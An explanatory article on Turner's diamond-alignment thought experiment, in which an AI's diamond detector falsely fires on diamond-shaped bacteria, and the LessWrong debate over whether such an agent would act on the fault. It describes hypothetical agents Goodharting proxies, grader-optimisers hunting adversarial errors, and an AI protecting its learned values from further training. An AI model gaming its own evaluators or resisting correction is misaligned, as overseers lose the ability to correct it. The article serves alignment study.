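# Faulty Internal Concept Detectors in Neural Networks, and the Diamond-Shaped Bacteria Example

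## The diamond detector and the bacteria example

A concept detector is a part of a neural network whose activity the rest of the network uses as a sign that a given object or property is present. The network learns its detectors during training, which covers only a sample of the situations it may later meet, so a detector can work well on the whole sample and still respond to something unrelated to its object. A false firing is strong activity in a detector when its object is absent, and the trigger is the pattern that causes it.

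The diamond-shaped bacteria example is a thought experiment about a fault of this kind. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, wrote it on the forum LessWrong in a comment on Turner's own essay about how one might train an AI to make diamonds. In the example, the AI's goal is to make diamonds, but its diamond detector also responds to plans for arranging bacteria in diamond shapes on one day of the year. Turner and other researchers disagree about how much such a fault would matter.

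### How a network comes to hold a concept

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights of their connections, adds them up and passes on a result, called its activity. Training changes the weights. In self-supervised learning, the most common kind of training, the network receives part of an image or a text and predicts the rest, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A network that has to predict the next frame of a jeweller's video does better if an internal signal tracks whether the stone in view is a diamond, so gradient descent tends to build one.

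A circuit is a set of connected units that together compute something identifiable. For example, units that respond to straight edges might feed units that respond to facets, and these might feed a signal that is high when a diamond is in view. This chain is a circuit, and the signal at its end, which other parts of the network use, is the detector. The detector may be one unit or a pattern spread over many. Turner calls this the "subcircuit" that computes the "diamond abstraction".

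Reward training, or reinforcement learning, works on actions instead of predictions. The network acts, receives a number, and an update makes the actions that preceded a high number more likely. A toy case shows what this does to detectors. Suppose an agent approaches an object with probability p, and p depends on a weighted sum of detector activities, where detector i has activity dᵢ and its connection to "approach" has weight wᵢ. If the agent approaches and receives reward R, the simplest policy-gradient rule changes each weight by

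Δwᵢ = η · R · (1 − p) · dᵢ

where η is a small constant, the learning rate. A detector that was silent at the time (dᵢ = 0) gets no change. One that was active gains influence over approaching if the reward was positive and loses it if the reward was negative. In a full network the update also reaches back into the circuits that compute the detectors, so reward can alter a concept as well as its influence.

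### Turner's training story

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tries to tell a plausible story in which fairly ordinary methods produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Alignment research asks whether people can give an AI the values they intend it to have. Turner uses diamonds to keep the problem simple, because using human values would first require settling what those values are. The AI in the story is even allowed to kill everyone, provided it ends up making diamonds rather than pursuing some odd substitute. Turner acknowledges making up many of the details, and thought language models were a likelier route to general AI than the story's robots learning from reward. Turner claims that some version of the outline would work.

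Training starts with a very large network learning to predict several kinds of data, which contain more diamonds than usual. Through this, the network develops a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own plans. Turner expects the world model to contain a diamond concept. This relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that many different learners settle on the same concepts that people use.

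Next, the network learns to imitate recordings of people acting in simulated environments, then moves on to a robot in the real world. In some recordings, people head for diamonds because they want them, so representing diamonds also helps the network imitate people's actions.

The trainers introduce reward only at this stage, and the robot earns it by going near a diamond. At first the diamond is in plain view. Turner expects the update to favour something like "IF diamond seen, THEN move towards it", because the network already has the concept and the movement and only needs to connect them. The result is a small shard, Turner's word for a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts. Turner's later essay *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) illustrates the idea with a liking for candy. One rule is to grab candy in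 the centre of view. Another is to set candy as a goal when hunger is high, sugar is low and the plan under consideration puts candy within reach. In Turner's view, valuing candy consists of having a few thousand rules like these.

The more strongly the detector responds, the more strongly the shard influences the agent's decisions. In Turner's story, this is an advantage, because the agent steers towards clear-cut cases and the trainers never have to specify what purity or arrangement of atoms counts as a diamond. But if something else activates the detector more than a real diamond does, the shard will favor that thing over the diamond.

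The agent then moves on to harder tasks, solving mazes and winning games of simulated chess, each of which ends beside a diamond. Reward at the end of a maze strengthens both the behaviour that got the agent through it and the agent's tendency to seek diamonds. Because diamonds are present at every reward and mazes only at some, the diamond shard gains the most overall. Turner adds lotteries to make the agent more of a maximiser, such as a choice between two certain diamonds, which carries a penalty, and an even chance of five, which carries a reward. Prediction training continues throughout and could in principle replace the diamond concept with something stranger and more efficient, but Turner argues that the concept is secure because decisions that rely on it keep earning reward.

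Late in the story, the AI starts to model its own decision-making and training. Turner expects that by then it can examine its circuits and protect its attraction to diamonds from further change. An AI that can do this might also discover that one of its detectors is faulty, and the bacteria example starts from such a discovery.

### Swapping the objects

While the diamond is in plain view, the detectors for "gem", "shiny thing" and "object" are active along with the one for "diamond", so the update strengthens the connections from all of them. The other three are proxies, meaning things that usually go with the intended target but are not the same as it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the everyday examples of measuring test scores when people care about education, and step counts when they care about health.

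Turner's remedy is to replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the agent for approaching them. The table below lists Turner's scenes and rewards, and its last column gives the proxy that each scene most obviously discourages.

| Scene | Reward for approaching | Proxy it works against |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Positive | – |
| A sapphire | Negative | "Gem" |
| A white shiny object that is not a diamond | Negative | "Shiny object" |
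| Five chairs | Negative | "Object" |
| A small object that is not a diamond | Negative | "Small object" |
| Nothing | None | – |

In the toy rule, with η at 0.1 and p at one half, approaching the diamond adds 0.05 to the weight of each active detector (diamond, gem, shiny and object). Approaching the sapphire subtracts roughly 0.05 from the gem, shiny and object weights, but doesn't change the diamond weight because the diamond detector is inactive. Approaching the white shiny object lowers the shiny and object weights again. Over repeated rounds, only the diamond detector's weight never decreases.

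Turner wants the swaps done early, in between 50 and 1,000 trials. At that point the agent knows nothing about the training process, so it cannot be avoiding sapphires merely to keep the trainers from altering it. Turner argues that an occasional mistake, such as a reward when no diamond was near, does little harm because it only slightly strengthens some stray habit, like turning around near walls.

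Turner also suggests looking inside the network to find which features a diamond activates, then choosing the scenes so that only the diamond feature leads to the right approach-or-avoid decision in every one. Charles Foster, who commented on a draft, suggested putting a label reading "diamond" beneath the stone to make the network's diamond representation more active, so that the update has a larger effect on it.

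Both measures help select the right detector over the alternatives, but they do much less to check the detector itself. A detector that fires for diamonds and for a certain arrangement of bacteria, but not for sapphires or chairs, would still sort all six scenes correctly.

### The bacteria example

The example came out of an argument about mistakes in the reward. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected under Turner's essay that human labellers make systematic errors, and that shards which fit those errors would outgrow the shard for diamonds. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope replied that training would produce many shards, each with a slightly different interpretation of what a diamond is, rather than a single corrupted one. Wentworth did not see why having many shards would help. Even if every shard could veto a plan, he argued, at least one would have to match exactly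 what people intended. If all of them are imperfect proxies, he wrote, there are most likely actions that "Goodhart" all of them at once, because conditions that make one proxy fail probably make many fail. To Goodhart a proxy is to increase it without a matching gain in the real target. The term comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

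Turner answered with the example of an AI that bids for plans it thinks lead to diamonds, meaning that its diamond shard makes those plans more likely to go ahead. The subcircuit that computes its diamond concept is only a "proxy" for a reliable one. For some reason, on the third Tuesday of the year, it also responds very strongly to plans that would arrange bacteria in certain diamond shapes. The AI does not learn of this until the end of its training. Turner's comment cites the essay with the candy example, which appeared on 29 November 2022, so the comment dates from that day or later.

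In this example the detector responds to plans, whereas in the early training scenes it responded to a stone in front of a camera. An agent that plans has to judge futures that do not exist yet. It can do so by using its world model to predict what a plan leads to, then applying the same diamond concept to the prediction. In Turner's rough pseudocode for such an agent, from the same essay, the agent starts with an empty plan, proposes changes, and accepts those that lead to more predicted diamonds. The detector could fire falsely at that last step in response to a plan that features the bacteria, even if no such bacteria exist.

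The example depends mainly on three stipulations. First, the detector is a proxy, which grants Wentworth's premise so that the argument can address its consequences. Second, the trigger is rare and arbitrary, so it could easily never come up in training. It requires the right organism, shape and date, and Turner offers no mechanism that would connect them. A diamond shape also has little in common with a diamond besides the English word. Third, the AI is ignorant of the fault only during training, when it therefore can do nothing about it. After training, the AI knows in the abstract that considering a bacteria plan would lead it to bid for one. Turner's conclusion that the agent would not pursue the plan relies on that knowledge.

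Turner said that he meant the case only to show the reasoning, and that it was no "slam dunk". It is also narrower than Wentworth's remark, because it involves one detector failing rather than many proxies failing together. The gap may be smaller than it looks, though, since Turner's finished AI has separate shards for acquiring diamonds, being near them, seeing them and producing them. If all four use the same detector, a single false firing would give them all the same wrong input.

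### Three places for the fault to lie

If an agent walks up to a sapphire or starts breeding bacteria in diamond patterns, we can't tell from its behaviour alone what went wrong. The comments under Turner's essay include several explanations, which require different fixes.

The trainers may have rewarded the wrong thing. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that learned to hold a grabber in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. The AI's concepts of ball and grasp could have been good, since the mistake was in how its behavior was judged.

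A network may also have a correct concept that does not drive its behaviour. *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), a reply to Turner, predicts that training would produce subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in stylised ways, or being close to a diamond. Such an agent might know exactly which stones are diamonds and still pursue glittering things. Turner asked why these subgoals should replace the pull towards diamonds instead of adding to it. But Turner agreed that getting the diamond shard to form properly is hard, called this a primary way for the story to go wrong, and thought relatively simple interventions would plausibly fix it.

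In the bacteria example, the agent's diamond detector is faulty. The trainers may have rewarded the agent correctly every time, and the diamond shard may be firmly in control, but the shard pulls the agent towards whatever the detector marks as a diamond. Turner distinguishes this problem from the previous one by listing how to ensure that the diamond abstraction forms and how to ensure that the diamond shard forms as separate open questions. Turner expected both to be settled early in training, when the network would be comparatively easy to inspect.

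Access to the network's internals would help distinguish these cases. If the agent approaches a sapphire but its diamond detector doesn't activate, something else is causing the behavior. If the detector does activate, the concept is faulty, though the reward may still be the cause, because trainers who keep rewarding the agent for approaching cubic zirconia will eventually reshape the detector too. Nothing in Turner's example suggests that the AI was rewarded for bacteria, so an audit of the rewards might find no problem, and the fault would show only in how the detector responds to a plan that includes the bacteria.

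## The argument over whether an agent would act on the fault

Once training is over, the AI in Turner's example knows that its diamond detector responds to certain formations of bacteria. Turner argues that it would leave the bacteria alone, because it can predict that they wouldn't get it any diamonds. Most of his critics accept that an agent would rather not fool itself, but they doubt that an agent whose idea of a diamond includes the bacteria would think it was being fooled.

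### Turner's argument from reflection

No agent can examine every possible plan, so it has to choose what to think about as well as what to do. Turner holds that an agent makes both kinds of choice based on its values. For example, a writer who suspects that another five minutes won't improve a paragraph moves on to the next one. She is making a reflective check by predicting where a line of thought would lead before pursuing it.

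In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences*, Turner applies this to an agent that values diamonds and picks plans by how many diamonds they lead to. Because the way it searches for plans also has consequences, the agent can forecast those too. Simulating a hostile superintelligence, which might talk it into a worthless plan, would probably leave it with fewer diamonds than looking for better ways to synthesise them. The agent therefore works on synthesis and never encounters the argument that would have fooled it.

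Turner applies the same reasoning to the bacteria plan. The agent knows that if it thought the plan through, its diamond shard would bid for it, but it predicts that doing so would lead to no diamonds. Turner adds that this abstract knowledge does not set off the false firing. So nothing motivates the agent to think the plan through, and it does something else.

Turner argues that values steer an agent's search for plans and are not the target of that search. The agent looks for futures with diamonds in them and uses its diamond detector as one tool for finding them. No part of the agent is trying to make the detector as active as possible. Turner compares the agent to a person who wants to spend time with friends. That person could look for a plan that would trick them into rating an evening as wonderfully sociable, but they don't, because they can foresee that they would spend it daydreaming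 alone.

Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. This case is a closer match to the bacteria, with the house corresponding to the trigger. If the man knows this about himself and isn't in the house, he will keep away from it and try to get rid of the trait. But he can tell from outside the house that what he does inside is wrong, and Turner's agent would need a similar way to tell that its response to the bacteria is wrong.

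Turner also argues that values can survive a good deal of damage. Someone who loses the rule "salivate on hearing the word candy" still values candy. But if their concept of candy were replaced with that of a flower, Turner expects they would eat flowers when hungry. The core concept has to stay roughly intact, and the bacteria fault is in the core concept.

### An agent that works for a grader

Turner developed the argument against a different design, in which one part of an AI proposes plans and a grader scores them. The grader is a procedure separate from the agent's own values. Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argue that such an agent will search for upward errors, meaning scores higher than the plan deserves. An adversarial input is one that a person or search process has selected because it makes a system err.

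They illustrate this with two schoolboys, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about doing whatever his model of his mother would rate as working hard. The two behave alike at first, but then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans that keep him near the teacher get slightly better ratings than they should. As he gets smarter he finds larger errors, until he discovers that scribbling certain runes on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees gets a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first boy has no reason to do this, because it involves no work.

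Turner (2022), in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, concedes that the first boy can still be fooled. A reader suggested that the boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that he might, and called it an upward error. One shard can also mislead another. The boy's taste for luxury might lead him to justify buying a golden laptop on the grounds that it helps the economy, which appeals to his altruism. Turner claims only that the boy isn't looking for such errors, whereas the grader's agent is. A grader would therefore have to judge correctly every plan a clever agent could devise, and Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train one that can withstand such an agent.

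*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, makes a similar distinction. Its main concern is that a main AI may have the incentive and ability to exploit the helper systems that assist in training it. An aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous even if an adversary could trick it.

But the contrast with graders protects the diamond detector less than it first appears to. Turner and Baker also consider an agent that searches all possible plans for the one that most strongly activates its own diamond shard. They write that such an agent would settle on objects that activate its diamond concept but aren't diamonds. This agent scores plans entirely internally, so having its own values instead of an outside grader isn't enough to keep an agent from acting on the fault. The agent must also not search for whatever activates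 its detector most.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected that the problem disappears from Turner's account only because the account leaves out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds as the programmer understands them, and it ends up valuing diamonds as the AI understands them. Where the two understandings differ, the programmer may see the AI exploiting a loophole when the AI sees itself as having found a clever new way of getting lots of diamonds. The same kind of gap exists between the programmer's understanding and a grader's.

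The two talked, and Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He then narrowed the definition of grader optimisation to cases where the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent pursues. This clarified the terms but did not resolve the underlying problem. In a published exchange with an unnamed critic, Turner answered a similar objection by saying that a child who prefers mocha is not searching for errors in a parent's preference for latte. If an AI's values differ from ours, its plans may be bad for us, but in Turner's view that is a separate problem from an agent fooling itself. An agent that sincerely values the bacteria will still fill its dishes with bacteria instead of making the diamonds people wanted.

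In the LessWrong discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a commenter called DaemonicSigil imagined an AI choosing what to think about next. It could simulate other superintelligences, research diamonds or research "liemonds", which are fakes that its values count as diamonds. The reflective AI rejects the simulation because it might get hacked. It then chooses liemonds because they are much easier to make than diamonds. This choice is correct by the AI's own values, so reflection could not reveal a mistake.

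DaemonicSigil later distinguished two ways an agent that wants a million dollars could end up without it. The agent might tamper with its own mind so that it believes it is rich. Turner's argument handles this case, because the agent judges the plan by its present values and predicts that it would end up deluded and without the money. Or the agent might print counterfeit notes and happen to value them as highly as real money. The bacteria plan resembles this second case, in which the agent predicts the outcome accurately and still likes it.

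Charles Foster (cfoster0) replied that the agent would have no particular reason to think of liemonds. It learned its habits of thought by getting real diamonds, so it would think about geology and synthesis. Making liemonds takes a different process, which an agent pursuing diamonds wouldn't arrive at by accident. This argument no longer depends on the agent recognising the fake, only on it never considering the plan. How likely that is depends on how the agent searches for plans.

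Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked what "error" could mean in Turner's account. Turner had said that an agent with values wants to avoid errors, while an agent serving a grader seeks them out. Shah answered that any agent able to reflect on its own standard will want to apply it correctly, whatever the standard is. If an agent can't reflect, it can be in error only relative to what the human wanted. Shah used the example of Bill, a character from Turner's essay whose only wish is to believe that he has acquired diamonds. Even Bill, Shah said, might study neuroscience before putting electrodes in his brain, to make sure that he would really be the one feeling the satisfaction. Bill would then be guarding against errors even though he had no diamonds.

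### Two agents with the same fault

Much of this dispute depends on which concept the agent uses for its reflective check. For example, two agents might have the same faulty detector and the same knowledge of how it behaves. On the third Tuesday of the year, each considers a plan to synthesise ten diamonds and a plan to grow bacteria. The detector scores the first plan at 10 and the second at 100.

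| | Synthesis plan | Bacteria plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds the plan would make | 10 | 0 |
| Detector's score | 10 | 100 |
| First agent's check, using a separate and sounder concept | 10 | 0 |
| Second agent's check, using the same detector | 10 | 100 |

The first agent's check uses another part of its world model, which tracks what substances are made of. This part predicts a dish of water, protein and fat with no carbon crystals, so the check returns zero. The agent now has two conflicting readings and a reason to distrust the higher one, so it drops the bacteria plan, as Turner says it would.

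The second agent predicts the same dish, then evaluates it with the detector, its only measure of diamonds. The detector returns 100, so the plan passes the check. More careful forecasting wouldn't help, because the forecast was already right.

Self-knowledge isn't enough to keep the second agent from acting on the fault. It knows that it would bid for the bacteria plan if it considered it, but it knows the same about its best plan for making diamonds. To count the bid as a mistake, it also has to believe that the bacteria aren't diamonds, and it can only judge that with the faulty detector. Turner gives the agent this belief in the example by saying that it predicts no diamonds.

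Turner's remark in brackets suggests one way the second agent might avoid acting on the fault. If a bare description of the plan does not make the detector fire falsely, the detector may return zero for the description and 100 for the full plan. The agent would then lose interest before reaching the trigger. In effect, the short description serves as a separate check, but only while the agent's forecasts are vague enough to leave the trigger out, and a capable agent has good reasons to make detailed forecasts.

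The rough program in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences* describes the second agent. A single function, diamondShard, scores every change to the plan. Turner warned that the program leaves a lot out, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it does omit the part that would catch the bacteria.

Vivek Hebbar, whom Turner quotes, suggested that an agent is loyal to an ideal standard, which its internal evaluator only approximates. The evaluator can infer that the plan it would score highest in a very wide search probably does badly by the ideal standard, and so advise against searching that way. Turner liked the comment but did not accept the ideal standard as a description of how people work. He thinks a person consists of "shards all the way down", so a second opinion about the bacteria has to come from another shard or another part of the world model.

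The second opinion must also affect what the agent does. Turner describes occasions when he thought he shouldn't open a certain webpage because it would change his values in a way he didn't endorse. The thought sometimes stops him and sometimes doesn't. An agent could likewise know that bacteria aren't diamonds and grow the bacteria anyway, if the detector influences its choices more than the knowledge does.

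### Where a second opinion could come from

One commenter under Nate Soares's reply to Turner argued that an AI containing a language model would have little trouble with the concept of a diamond. Such a model has learned about the crystal structure, hardness, optical properties, price and uses of diamonds, along with many facts about carbon. Together, these connected facts would identify the right concept even if the AI represented the world in a very alien way. This is a good reason to expect that the AI has the knowledge it needs to check whether something is a diamond. A world model that represented bacteria as carbon crystals would wrongly predict what happens when someone wipes the dish clean, and training on prediction would correct the error.

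However, the facts may be in the network without the detector using them. The same commenter acknowledged that the problem of making the AI pursue diamonds, rather than a biased estimate of them, remained unsolved. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes (2025) responds to people who point out that language models give sensible answers about whether some strange science-fiction scenario would be good for humanity. He argues that such scenarios are not really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. By that standard, bacteria in diamond shapes would be an easy test of a model's knowledge, since any textbook says what bacteria are.

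Quintin Pope's reply to Wentworth suggests another way the fault might be caught. If training produces many shards with slightly different concepts of a diamond, one of them may not mistake the bacteria for diamonds. Pope expected the differences to appear as preferences, such as for cut, shiny stones over giant slabs of pure diamond, because human labellers think of diamonds as jewellery. Turner thought that more shards made it more likely that some part of the agent wants the right thing, and compared them to interests at a bargaining table.

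Wentworth objected that imperfect proxies tend to fail under the same conditions. Suppose ten detectors each fire falsely on one plan in a thousand. If their faults are independent, all ten fail together on one plan in 10³⁰, which no search will ever find. If all ten take their input from the same faulty circuit, they fail together on one plan in a thousand, and the extra nine provide no more protection. Wentworth also pointed out that a group of similar shards with enough weight can control the agent's behaviour even when other shards weigh against it. To stop the plan, an opposing shard would need both a more accurate concept of diamonds and enough influence.

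Mistakes in the rewards can produce shards that share a fault. Turner asked Wentworth what would go wrong if trainers rewarded the agent 99% of the time for cut gems and 90% of the time for uncut ones. Wentworth answered that not much would, because in both cases the trainers only fail to give some rewards. The dangerous error is to reward the agent for approaching a convincing fake. A network could well have a concept that covers both real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people, since jewellers use both in similar ways. A "looks like diamond" shard built on that concept would fit every reward, including the mistaken ones. It would become stronger than the shard for real diamonds and would determine what the agent did when the two shards favoured different actions.

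Turner replied that the agent would also earn rewards in video games and text adventures, where a stone's appearance rarely matters, so the "looks like diamond" shard would gain little. They also disagreed about how quickly a shard's advantage would compound. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the number of bits it predicts correctly. If each bit doubled the weight, ten extra bits would multiply it by about a thousand. Turner had assumed that the effect of the error rate was closer to linear. Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend on exponential growth, because several other conditions would also produce an agent that cares about the proxy. Neither offered measurements of the growth.

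Nobody in Turner's example rewards the AI for bacteria, so Wentworth's mechanism doesn't explain that fault. But the mechanism does limit what trainers can do about such faults, because they can penalise the agent for approaching a fake only if they can tell it's fake.

### Reflection can protect a mistake

Soares doubted that an agent would still pursue diamonds after reflecting on its values. He argued that an agent trained this way would have many shards, and that the outcome would depend heavily on how it resolved conflicts among them. He gave the example of a person who strongly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment won't necessarily survive reflection, he argued, just because it is stronger. Soares expected the AI to fill the universe with something other than diamond.

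Turner agreed that the process is sensitive and said it needed more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. But he saw a simple reason for optimism: if the agent considered adopting values that wouldn't lead to diamonds, its diamond shard would bid against them. In an imagined dialogue in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences*, Turner has Soares ask whether a smarter agent would consider more options and so run into more errors. Turner answers that the agent wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that led it to delude itself. Both answers work for the agent with a separate check, but in the agent without one, the diamond shard would bid for values that led to the right kind of bacteria.

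Byrnes later split the question in two in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), which proposed finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AI and making it a very strong desire. The first question was whether the AI would change itself so as to believe falsely that people were flourishing. Byrnes thought it wouldn't, just as he wouldn't respond to a supervillain's threat to blow up the moon by making himself believe that the moon was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. The second was how we would know that the chosen activity stands for human flourishing, and not for someone saying the words "human flourishing". The moon example doesn't answer this second question.

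By August 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he describes a choice between two dangers. If training keeps adjusting an AI's desires to fit its rewards, the desires will also fit the errors in the rewards. If training stops adjusting the desires, the AI's concepts may generalize in unexpected ways. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, and a new situation can match some of them very well and others badly.

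An AI might stop the adjusting by itself. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He lists Turner's diamond story among the hopeful examples because the AI in it protects a desire its makers intended. The same behaviour is harmful if the desire is wrong, because the AI then avoids correction. Turner's agent guards its diamond concept against further training, and if it doesn't regard the bacteria as a fault, it will also guard the part of the concept that includes them.

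Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because they themselves have a second source of judgement. When a person wonders whether some odd future counts as human flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. Those reactions come partly from innate drives, which the person can consult repeatedly. An AI that has only learned the concept has no such drives. One commenter argued that models such as Claude Opus already reason about unfamiliar cases with moral intuitions from their training, and that it isn't clear why those should be worse. In terms of the two agents above, Byrnes and the commenter disagree about whether an AI would have a separate check.

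### The optimiser's curse

Even an agent with a good check can fail if it considers enough plans, because of the optimiser's curse, which is the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. Every estimate contains some error, so choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options that have been overestimated. The effect gets stronger as more options are compared. Turner accepts this, but says that its severity varies. If he is grumpy while considering the second of three research projects, he may choose badly, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

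The bacteria make for a more extreme case. Suppose that one plan in a million contains the trigger, and that any plan containing it outscores every honest plan. An agent draws n plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. It picks a faulty plan whenever there is at least one in the draw, which has probability

P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

A reflective check that catches each faulty plan with 99% probability and passes every sound one would make faulty plans a hundred times rarer, or about one in a hundred million.

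| Plans compared | Faulty plans expected | Chance of picking one, no check | Chance with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

An agent that compares a thousand plans can have this fault for a long time without showing it. If it compares 10 million, it picks a faulty one almost every time. The check lowers that to about 10%, but an agent that compares a hundred times as many plans again picks a faulty one almost every time. The failure rate rises because the agent searches more plans, not because the detector gets worse between the first row of the table and the last.

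This is also a simple case of Goodhart's law. Among ordinary plans, a higher score goes with more diamonds, so choosing by score works well. But the very highest scores go to plans involving the bacteria, so choosing by score at that extreme produces no diamonds. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the detector. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion compared it to players of a homemade role-playing game finding that the rules let them mix bread, garlic and a healing potion into an enormous explosion. The players are applying the rules very thoroughly, not working against the game master.

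The table assumes that the check has an independent chance of catching each faulty plan. But all the faulty plans contain the same trigger, so the check may well catch either all of them or none. If it has a 99% chance of recognising the trigger at all, the agent's risk never rises above 1%, however many plans the agent compares. If the check uses the faulty detector, it catches none, and the "no check" column applies.

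The usual statistical remedy is to distrust very high estimates, using prior knowledge of how good the options are likely to be and how large the errors are. Turner and Baker quote a warning that if this prior knowledge is also flawed, a wide enough search will find that flaw too. Still, the remedy suggests a check that needs no second concept of a diamond. In the worked example, no plan that makes real diamonds can score as high as one that triggers the fault, so an agent that knew the highest score possible with real diamonds could reject any plan above it. But if the agent's estimate of that limit were too low, it would also reject a real breakthrough in making diamonds.

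### Plans that are not drawn at random

Turner would object to the table, because no sensible agent draws its plans at random from all the possible ones. The agent proposes plans using what it has learned, and can decline to explore directions it expects to end badly. Turner therefore expects the agent to overestimate the plans it considers by only a small amount.

In the worked example, the agent's habits of thought change the one-in-a-million rate. If they lead to a bacteria plan only once in a trillion proposals, 10 million proposals have a 0.001% chance of including one. Foster compared this to generating images. If you search all possible arrangements of pixels for the one that a face-recognition program scores highest, you are likely to get a meaningless pattern that the program wrongly scores as a face. If you instead generate 10,000 images with a model trained on photographs and choose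 the one with the highest score, you can expect a picture of a face.

But a search can also make faulty plans more common than they would be at random. DaemonicSigil described an agent that samples possible futures with probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is a future's score and a smaller T makes the score matter more. Suppose again that one plan in a million is faulty, and that all the honest plans have about the same score. Faulty plans then make up about half of what the agent samples once their score is 13.8 × T higher, because e^13.8 is roughly a million. Foster agreed that this kind of agent would need a detector without exploitable faults, but argued that sampling this way is a poor way to build a planner.

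Turner's rough program falls somewhere in between. At each step it generates five changes to the current plan and accepts the first one that improves the score. Whether this leads to the bacteria depends on how the detector responds to partial formations. If it fires only for the complete formation on the right day, a half-finished bacteria plan scores no better than any other useless plan, and the agent would have to find the complete plan in a single change. If it fires a little for a rough diamond, each improvement to the shape raises the score, and the agent can get there in small steps without setting out to look for an error. Turner says that the detector responds very strongly to certain formations, but not how it responds to near misses.

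Kokotajlo, a commenter under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, asked Turner what separates thinking long and hard about what to do from searching for a plan that will appeal to you. He suggested that the two are the same in the limit where someone considers every possible plan. Turner was confident that they are not, but had not worked out a rule for which high-scoring plans an agent would decline to think through. He thought the question looked tractable.

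Experience would also change which plans the agent considers. DaemonicSigil warned against continuing to train the part of an agent that proposes actions after the part that judges them has stopped learning. Foster replied that a capable agent would have to keep updating both. Updating both helps if something outside the detector, such as a trainer who withholds the reward, reveals that the bacteria were worthless. If the only feedback is the detector's own score, a single bacteria plan that the agent finds by chance will count as a great success, and the agent will propose similar plans more readily afterward.

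## Why training may leave a false firing in place

Turner doesn't explain why the diamond detector is faulty or how the fault persists through training. Ordinary training could leave the fault in place, because gradient descent corrects only errors that occur on the training data.

### The missing error signal

Suppose a diamond detector adds up three inputs, which measure sparkle, facets and diamond-shaped outlines, then subtracts 2. If the result is negative, it stays silent:

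d = max(0, sparkle + facets + outlines − 2)

A cut diamond scores 1 on each input, so d is 1. The ace of diamonds scores 1 for outline and 0 on the other inputs, so d is 0. A bacterial colony that repeats the shape twelve times scores 12 for outline, so d is 10, ten times the response to a real diamond.

If no training example has more than one outline, the detector gets every example right. A detector that ignored all outlines after the first would give the same results on those examples, so they provide no basis for replacing one detector with the other.

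Even if the bacteria come up in training, training may not correct the false firing. It can do so only if the firing changes what the network does and the training procedure scores the result as worse. In reward training, for example, an agent might consider a plan involving the bacteria and then choose something else for an unrelated reason, so the trainers see no bacteria and give no penalty. In prediction training, the false firing produces an error only if some prediction depends on it.

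If the agent does grow the bacteria and gets a penalty, the toy rule for reward training lowers the weight between the diamond detector and "approach". This also makes the agent less likely to approach real diamonds, and the next rewarded diamond raises the weight again. In a full network, the update also lowers the detector's weight on outlines. But large networks are trained with small learning rates, so a single penalty would usually make only a small difference.

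### Weight decay and shared weights

Training can change a detector's response even if that response causes no errors. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000. A weight that receives no other updates keeps about 37% of its size after 100,000 steps, and less than 0.01% after a million. A connection that only responded to the bacteria would therefore shrink to almost nothing in a long enough run.

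The fault in the example has no such connection. It comes from the weight on outlines, which the detector also needs to respond to real diamonds. When decay shrinks that weight, the detector responds less to real diamonds, which causes errors, and gradient descent restores the weight. Weight decay therefore tends to remove only faults whose weights do nothing useful.

Because other tasks use the same circuits as the detector, training on them can also change a fault by accident. If the network later learns to read road signs, the updates may alter the circuit that counts outlines, and the detector's response to the bacteria could drop from 10 to zero or rise to 30. While the bacteria are absent from training, training doesn't push these changes towards correcting the fault, and they could equally make the detector respond to something new.

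### How often the trigger comes up

Suppose the agent considers 10 million plans in training, spread evenly over the year, and one in 10 million involves the right bacteria. We'd expect one bacteria plan, with a one in 365 chance of falling on the right day, so training would probably never include the trigger. Suppose that after training, the agent considers a billion plans, and its work now involves the right bacteria in one plan in 10,000.

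| | Training | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Plans considered | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Share with the right bacteria | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bacteria plans expected | 1 | 100,000 |
| Expected on the right day | 0.003 | About 270 |
| Chance of at least one false firing | 0.3% | Almost 100% |

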